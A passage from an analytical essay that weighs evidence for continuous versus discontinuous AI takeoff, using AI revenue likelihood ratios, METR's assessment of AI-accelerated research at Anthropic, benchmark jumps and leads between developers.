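These results might mean that near-term questions are uninformative, or only that people cannot predict what will change their minds. The project found some evidence for the second explanation. Concerned participants generally said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts. Yet during those two months, one of them cut their forecast from 60 to 30 percent, partly because the public and governments had started to take the danger seriously. Two others made smaller cuts for similar reasons.

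Participants' answers could also depend on how long they thought. One question asked about two separate disasters in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37 percent. When the group later spent an hour on the question, the median answer was 17 percent, below the group's initial estimate of the risk. Individual answers after the hour ranged from 6 to 90 percent.

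Participants may also have interpreted the same question differently. If a question asks them to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, a worried participant may picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic may picture a trivial case that just meets the definition. Their forecasts would then suggest that they disagree about what such an event means, even though they might make the same update after seeing the same real event.

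So the figure of 5 percent is probably not a reliable estimate of how much minds will change by 2030. The real change could be several times larger, and it could go in a direction nobody stated. But this doesn't make bets easier to arrange. Two people can agree on terms only if they can say beforehand what an event would imply, and these participants apparently couldn't, even after weeks of paid work. The organisers can learn more by asking the same people again once the questions resolve. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed account since published in *Risk Analysis*, refers in its subtitle to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration.

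### Questions in combination

The project also asked about each event separately, so it may have missed some of the evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks two events are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of happening. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 80 percent if both happen and 10 percent otherwise, so her forecast today is about 16 percent. Learning whether one event will happen is worth 7 percent as much to her as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Learning about both is worth 23 percent as much, well over the 14 percent she would get by adding their separate values.

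A conditional tree is meant to identify which questions would be most informative, given the answers to earlier ones. Forecasters start with one question and estimate the probability of each answer. They then choose the most informative follow-up question for a yes and for a no, and continue along each branch. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees project (2024) used forecasts from AI experts to build a tree that would be as informative as possible about AI risk. Some of the experts' questions became candidates in the adversarial collaboration.

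A tree of questions could suit the takeoff dispute better than a list, because the meaning of one observation often depends on another. If AI has taken over most AI research and progress still speeds up only gradually, that is evidence for Christiano. Yudkowsky also expects gradual progress if AI has taken over very little of the research. But the number of branches doubles with every question, and each new forecast depends on a more specific imagined future. People who changed their answers so much after an hour's thought about a single event may not have stable opinions about a combination of four.

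### A list of agreements

Opponents can also write down what they agree on. In 2025, members of the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* members expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect effects more like those of electricity or the internet, which spread gradually through the economy. But both groups agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a much stronger form of general AI, that most existing benchmarks will probably soon be too easy, and that AI may keep failing at some mundane tasks.

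If both sides believe what they signed, a bet on whether models will master today's benchmarks would do almost nothing to show which side is right. They disagree about how soon the stronger AI will arrive and how quickly the world would change around it. This disagreement also differs from the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because the takeoff in *AI 2027* is itself continuous.

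## Observations that could tell the views apart before transformative AI

Christiano thinks AI revenue has been separating the two views for years. In a 2023 exchange with Byrnes, who expects a still undiscovered brain-like algorithm to cause a sharp break, Christiano proposed revenue as a rough measure of AI's impact before explosive growth begins. Gradualists expect general AI systems to be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. Believers in a sharp break expect less, but had never told Christiano how much less.

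### What $131 billion a year implies

Christiano supplied the missing forecast himself, guessing that on the discontinuous view, AI revenue just before the break would be between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. The bottom of the range corresponds to a team of ten people in a basement, and the top is a little short of what gradualists expect. He spread the probability evenly on a log scale, so a break with revenue between $10 million and $100 million is as likely as one with revenue between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

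Whenever revenue passes a level without a break, the discontinuous view loses the probability it had placed below that level. The continuous view loses nothing, because it implies that revenue will pass every level on the way up. At revenue of R dollars a year, the likelihood ratio in favour of the continuous view is

$$\frac{6}{13-\log_{10}R}.$$

Christiano later offered to raise the ceiling to $100 trillion, which is more generous to the other side. The ratio is then 7/(14 − log₁₀R).

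| AI revenue per year | Ratio with a $10 trillion ceiling | Ratio with a $100 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (his guess for 2023) | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| $10 billion | 2 | 1.8 |
| $100 billion | 3 | 2.3 |
| $131 billion (late 2026) | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| $1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |
| $10 trillion | no limit | 7 |

The late-2026 figure is the sum of Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualised revenue. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, according to the stock-market filing described in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November and had not grown in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). That conflicts with Mills (2026), who reported in *Scoop* in September that people familiar with OpenAI's finances put the company's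 figure near $70 billion.

The conflict hardly matters for this argument. With $70 billion for OpenAI, the first ratio rises from 3.2 to 3.3, and if the true total were half of $131 billion, the ratio would still be 2.7. Most accounting problems also make little difference on the log scale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Christiano had warned that revenue depends on unimportant details, such as which transactions happen inside one firm, and suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure.

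Between 2023 and late 2026 the ratio rose from 1.5 to 3.2, adding about 1.1 bits of evidence for the continuous view. The Olympiad bet provided one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view, so someone who took both calculations at face value would end up with roughly the same odds she started with.

AI revenue is still tiny next to the amounts gradualists have in mind. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* cites a World Bank figure of $118 trillion for world output last year, so the two companies' combined revenue is about a tenth of one percent of it. That revenue would have to double a little over six times to reach $10 trillion, which would take almost three years if both companies kept growing at their third-quarter rate of nearly 50 percent a quarter.

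Growth has been slowing, however. Anthropic's revenue had risen by more than 140 percent in the quarter before. So far, Todd seems to have been right to suggest, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic was behind the apparent acceleration in AI revenue and that its growth might fall back to the industry's rate once it caught up with OpenAI.

Christiano described one realistic way to expect a sharp break without forecasting anything about today's systems, which is to believe that AGI will arrive so soon that less capable systems won't have time to earn much. By November 2026, he himself gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. If AI revenue quadrupled in that year, it would reach only about $500 billion, well inside the range he had assigned to the discontinuous view.

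### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes rejected the whole procedure. He thought a fast takeoff was probable, but he didn't regard language models as an early form of AGI, so his theory implied nothing about their earnings. He compared his theory to the law of conservation of energy, which gives no prediction for the half-life of tritium. Nobody would say that the law implicitly spreads probability over half-lives from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, or think less of the law once somebody measures the half-life.

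Christiano replied that this defence works for a theory of AGI but not for a theory of takeoff. If language models transform the world before anyone finds Byrnes's algorithm, the takeoff will have been slow, and the algorithm will matter much less. Someone who predicts a fast takeoff must therefore believe in some limit on what earlier systems will do, and Christiano wanted to know where Byrnes placed it. Byrnes could put all his probability on a limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and then a revenue of $100 billion would not be evidence either way. But Christiano couldn't see a principled reason why earlier systems could have an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

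Byrnes suggested that the impact of ordinary AI might level off at around that of the internet or the car. He also thought the low end of Christiano's range was never plausible. People had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s, and translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so he thought it would have been very unreasonable to predict that ordinary AI would never earn $1 billion. He argued that Christiano's theory deserves no credit for the obvious prediction that AI will be worth more than $1 billion, and that its controversial prediction is that AI will be worth more than $100 trillion.

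His point changes the ratio considerably. If the discontinuous view's range starts at $1 billion and still ends at $10 trillion, the ratio at $131 billion is 2.1. If the range starts at $60 billion, because everyone should have expected AI to earn at least as much as one existing industry, the ratio is 1.2.

Christiano seems right that a prediction of fast takeoff limits what earlier AI can do, so high enough revenue from that AI must count against the prediction. But the size of the update so far depends on a forecast that nobody on the other side made, and Christiano's version of that forecast favors his own view. The argument can support an update of about 1.2 to 3.2 at most. Byrnes did later spend some time working out where language models would level off. He kept most of the details private, but he expected the models mainly to assist skilled people, not replace them.

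They also disagreed about whether revenue adds anything to what people can see for themselves. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models can do should change their mind, but he thought he learned little more from the revenue figure. Christiano answered that it had not been obvious beforehand that a model trained to imitate text could handle customer support or help programmers, and that revenue shows how general such abilities are. The 2026 figures are slightly weaker evidence of generality than they look, because much of Anthropic's growth came from programming.

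### Evidence that can favour only one side

One might complain that Christiano's test can never come out in favour of a sharp break. He accepted this and thought it unavoidable. Suppose Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, and Bob thinks it will end at a random moment between 0 and 1. If the world still exists at time t, Alice had given that a probability of 1 and Bob had given it 1 − t. The ratio in Alice's favour is

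$$\frac{1}{1-t}.$$

The expression equals 2 at the halfway point and 10 at t = 0.9. The revenue formula is the same expression, with t as the share of the log scale that revenue has covered. With revenue at $131 billion and a ceiling of $10 trillion, that share is 69 percent.

This is fair, because Bob's theory has decisive evidence too, but all of it arrives at the moment the world ends, earlier than Alice's theory allows. Until then, an onlooker can only lose confidence in Bob's theory, even if it is right. Averaged over the moments at which Bob's world might end, the evidence against his theory just beforehand is 1.44 bits. An onlooker who started at even odds and received that much evidence would give his theory a 27 percent chance on the last day.

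Both theories therefore predict that the evidence will favour Alice for as long as anyone can collect it, so only the amount of that evidence is informative. The amount depends on how much probability Bob had placed on an early end. If Yudkowsky never thought a break likely before, say, 2030, then the five ordinary years since the 2021 debate are almost no evidence against his view.

This is also why Christiano found Yudkowsky's position frustrating: he thought it allowed "anything goes" until right at the end, and that its defenders were not admitting that the years of growing revenue counted against them. A better test would be an observation that could surprise either side while there is still time to react.

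### AI's effect on AI research

The speed of AI research comes closest to such a test. Christiano's crossover argument implies that AI research will run at about twice its old pace for a long time before it reaches ten times the old pace. If the discontinuous view is right, AI may add little to the pace until shortly before the break, and the pace may then leap. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues say that the leading indicator most relevant to possible discontinuities is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that forecasters with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

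In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D its Claude models do. The index rated Claude as leading 26 percent of that work in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. Because "leads" is a threshold, the figure can make the change look more sudden than it was, just as all-or-nothing scoring does. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The company said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

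METR reached a different conclusion two months later. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, training data and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

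The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

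In the formula for the crossover, AI contributes *a* times as much as humans do. If 80 percent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, *a* is about 0.7, not far from 1, where the two contributions are equal. With METR's wider range, *a* could be anything from 0.2 to 1.6, so the crossover may be well ahead or already past. The formula also treats AI's work as a separate contribution, but Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that research doesn't yet depend mainly on fully autonomous work.

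There are several reasons to distrust the twofold figure:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in everything else.
- Progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow.
- The estimate depends on a few unreleased models. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest of them, gave 1.7.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, estimating in informal Slack polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, if the steps of a project have to follow one another, and AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster but leaves the rest unchanged, the project goes only twice as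 fast. At 80 percent it goes 3.8 times as fast, and at 95 percent, 7.7 times. The last few tasks that need people slow the project a great deal, so a model that took over several of them at once could raise the pace very abruptly. Even if the 12-fold estimate were accurate for individuals, it would be compatible with either view.

The finding surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace this year. Zvi thought nobody should have been surprised, because about six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

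Anthropic and METR have also disagreed about what these measurements mean for Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

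Christiano predicted a twofold pace, and Yudkowsky never ruled it out. Suppose gradualists would have given a 90 percent chance that the pace would stay near twofold for a good while before reaching tenfold, and believers in a sharp break would have given 40 percent. Seeing this happen would then favor the gradualists by a likelihood ratio of a little over 2. So far we have seen only the first part, the twofold pace itself. It has lasted a year at most, and nobody knows how long it will continue.

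If the pace of research followed the smooth curve described earlier, whose successive doublings take 12, 6 and 3 months, it would rise from two to ten times the old rate in a little under ten months. 2027 would then contain many months at three, four and five times the old rate. A jump from twofold to tenfold with one new model would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but its view of them changed several times during the assessment and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

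Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, would count it as a sign of discontinuity if AI systems materially improved their own training without human oversight. This would not separate Christiano from Yudkowsky, since both expect it. Makrehchi also takes the continued success of simple scaling models as support for continuity, but this would not separate them either, because Yudkowsky expects those models to keep working until very late.

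### Jumps from one model to the next

A new model that was far better than its predecessor would also support the discontinuous view. The largest step between record-holders on Epoch's Capabilities Index came in 2024, when the top score rose from 130.0 to 135.9. Epoch puts the trend since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, so the step equals just under five months of progress at that pace, or about nine months at the slower pace before then. Neither figure subtracts the time that passed between the two models, so the actual lead over the trend was smaller.

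AI Impacts would require a lead of ten years, or 150 points at the recent pace. Scores on this index rose only about 41 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so no plausible model could pass that test on it. Even a lead of one or two years would stand out, and no model so far has come close to one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Faster progress from a new kind of model mildly supports Yudkowsky's view, since he expects new ideas to matter. But the speed-up was spread over many models from several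 developers, as Christiano would expect.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the most discussed candidate for a jump in 2026. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* compares its index score with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The gain converts to about 2.9 doublings of METR's time horizon, which would raise it from tasks of 12 hours to tasks of 87 hours. At the trend since 2024, 2.9 doublings take about eight and a half months, so Mythos Preview arrived about six months early.

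The 87-hour figure is an extrapolation. METR measured "at least 16 hours", the point at which its tasks stop being reliable. Todd cautioned that Mythos was a single data point and that its lead might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR later found no faster growth in training compute that would explain the year's acceleration. This partly addresses Todd's concern, but it does not show how much of Mythos's lead came from compute.

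A six-month lead is hard to use as evidence because it is consistent with both views. Gradualists expect some models to arrive several months early, and Yudkowsky's view doesn't require early models to jump in capability.

### Leads between developers

Long leads would support the discontinuous view, because a developer with a decisive new idea should pull away from the rest. Instead, the lead has changed quickly. On the testing company Artificial Analysis's composite index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 points on 7 September 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic also overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026, and The Straits Times reports that OpenAI then regained momentum with new models and lower prices.

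Companies that publish their models' weights, so that anyone can run them, trail the leading developers but remain competitive. Xiaomi claimed 46 points on the same index for its best open model in September, about 12 points behind. This suggests that the leaders' advantage comes more from money and a few months' head start than from any secret. If Anthropic or OpenAI had found something like Byrnes's algorithm, the gap would probably widen with each release.

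This evidence only mildly favours the continuous view. Yudkowsky's decisive system may come from a project that isn't competing yet. If so, close competition among today's leaders isn't evidence about it. The public rankings also leave out the strongest models. When METR published its assessment, Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI and Google have equivalents.

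### From near zero to near perfect in months

Some benchmark scores have risen so fast in 2026 that they look like discontinuities. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent at its release in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on 3 September. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent at launch in July 2025 to 98 percent in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the problem set between those dates, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

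The ARC-AGI-3 results look much less abrupt if we treat the score as a chance of success and convert it to odds. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July, or roughly threefold a month, and then 3.9-fold in the six weeks to September, again close to threefold a month. Three points cannot establish a trend, and each came from a different model. But the apparent jump is at least consistent with steady improvement that happened to pass through the range where percentages change fastest.

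The same benchmark shows that a jump can easily come from the test setup. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, it also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The second harness used tools OpenAI designed to manage which information the model keeps available during a long task. Critics could call that an unfair advantage, and the Foundation treats the lower score as the comparable one. But the harness is also an example of a small addition that makes an existing model far more useful, which is how Yudkowsky described GPT-3's missing piece in 2021.

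Neither side forecast how benchmark scores would rise, so it is hard to give either much credit. Test designers pick problems that current models fail, so scores start low and can only go up. A fast rise would count against gradualism only if someone showed that a smoother measure of the same ability had also jumped.

### Yardsticks that run out

A measure of AI progress often becomes unreliable before two forecasts differ enough for it to distinguish them. This happens with METR's time horizon in the earlier example, where a steady and an accelerating curve both start at one hour. After 14 months, the accelerating curve reaches 16 hours and the steady one reaches 11. That difference is within the measurement error, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

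Real forecasts have the same problem. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* compares three paths from early 2026 for the length of tasks AI models can complete. In one, that length keeps doubling every 7 months, the original rate. In another, it doubles every 3.5 months, the recent rate. In the third, growth slows from the recent rate to the original one by the end of the year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of just under 5 hours in November 2025, the 7-month rate gives about 16 hours after a year, and the 3.5-month rate gives about 52. Even 16 hours is at the limit of what the tests can measure, and the post adds that the recent speed-up might be an artifact of the measurements.

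Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate (models reach nearly full marks) within two years of release. FrontierMath Tier 4 took 14 months, and the stricter version of ARC-AGI-3 is well on the way to saturation after six. Sarma and colleagues recommend private test sets, tests that change every month, and monitoring designed to detect breaks in trends as well as extend them. A composite index can postpone the problem by adding harder tests, but near the top of its range, scores depend on the few tests that no model has mastered. If a new model passes all of those, its score won't show whether its abilities are slightly or far beyond what the tests can measure.

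Harder tests also take longer to run. To check whether an AI can do a three-month project, researchers need people who have done such projects and a way to judge the results, and they need many such projects. If the length of the tasks models can handle grows tenfold a year, a test suite that takes a year to build must use tasks ten times longer than current models can handle. If the pace doubles during that year, the suite will be too easy by the time it is finished.

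AI revenue will not reach a ceiling as a measure of progress until AI earns a large share of world output. But it lags behind progress, because customers need time to adopt a model and companies report their sales months later. A six-month loop of AI improving AI could be over before companies complete their accounts for that period.

### Evidence that stays inside laboratories

Measurements of unreleased models have already changed what outsiders can conclude about 2026. Zvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that the pace of progress stayed the same, apart from one jump at Mythos. Once the internal models are added to the graph, that account no longer fits, and progress looks like it accelerated that year. A single jump on a steady trend and an acceleration are different answers to the question in dispute.

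Delays before release could create false jumps too. Suppose a company waits three months between finishing a model and releasing it. If progress runs at twice its old pace, the company's internal models advance in that time by what used to take six months. At ten times the old pace, they advance by what used to take two and a half years. Even if progress inside the company were smooth, outsiders would see a huge jump when it released the next model, or no progress at all if it never released it.

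In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders have trouble judging how fast AI research is going because most of it happens inside the leading laboratories. Anthropic invited METR in for that reason. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much.

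Access did not make the evidence public, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to reproduce it. His reason is serious, but it will apply with even more force if the speed-up grows, and better evidence about a feedback loop may be more dangerous to publish.

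Sarma and colleagues think laboratories could measure how much research AI has automated far better than outside observers could. They also understand why no laboratory wants to be the first to disclose its figures, which could help competitors or attract regulators. They suggest that laboratories agree on common measures now and share the results later if coordination becomes necessary. METR's assessment covers one company, and even a complete version would not show whether another was further along.

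### How strongly each observation would count

Each likelihood ratio in this table is the author's rough judgement of how much more probable the observation is on the view it favours, counting only evidence that arrives after late 2026. Because the observations overlap, multiplying the ratios together would count some evidence twice.

| Observation | View it favours | Ratio | Position in late 2026 |
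|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue passes $1 trillion a year with no break | Continuous | 1.2 to 2 | About $131 billion |
| AI revenue passes $10 trillion a year with no break | Continuous | 5 or more | Six doublings away |
| AI research spends another year at two to five times its old pace | Continuous | 2 | Perhaps twofold, at one company |
| The pace goes from about twofold to tenfold with one new model | Discontinuous | 5 to 10 | Not seen |
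| A new model arrives two or more years ahead of the index trend | Discontinuous | 5 | Largest lead about six months |
| One developer stays a year ahead of all the others | Discontinuous | 2 | Not seen among public models |
| A small project with a new kind of algorithm overtakes language models | Discontinuous | 10 or more | Not seen |
| A new benchmark goes from near zero to near perfect within a year | Neither | About 1 | Close to happening on ARC-AGI-3 |
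| Another year of smooth trends on public benchmarks | Continuous | 1.1 | Usual so far |
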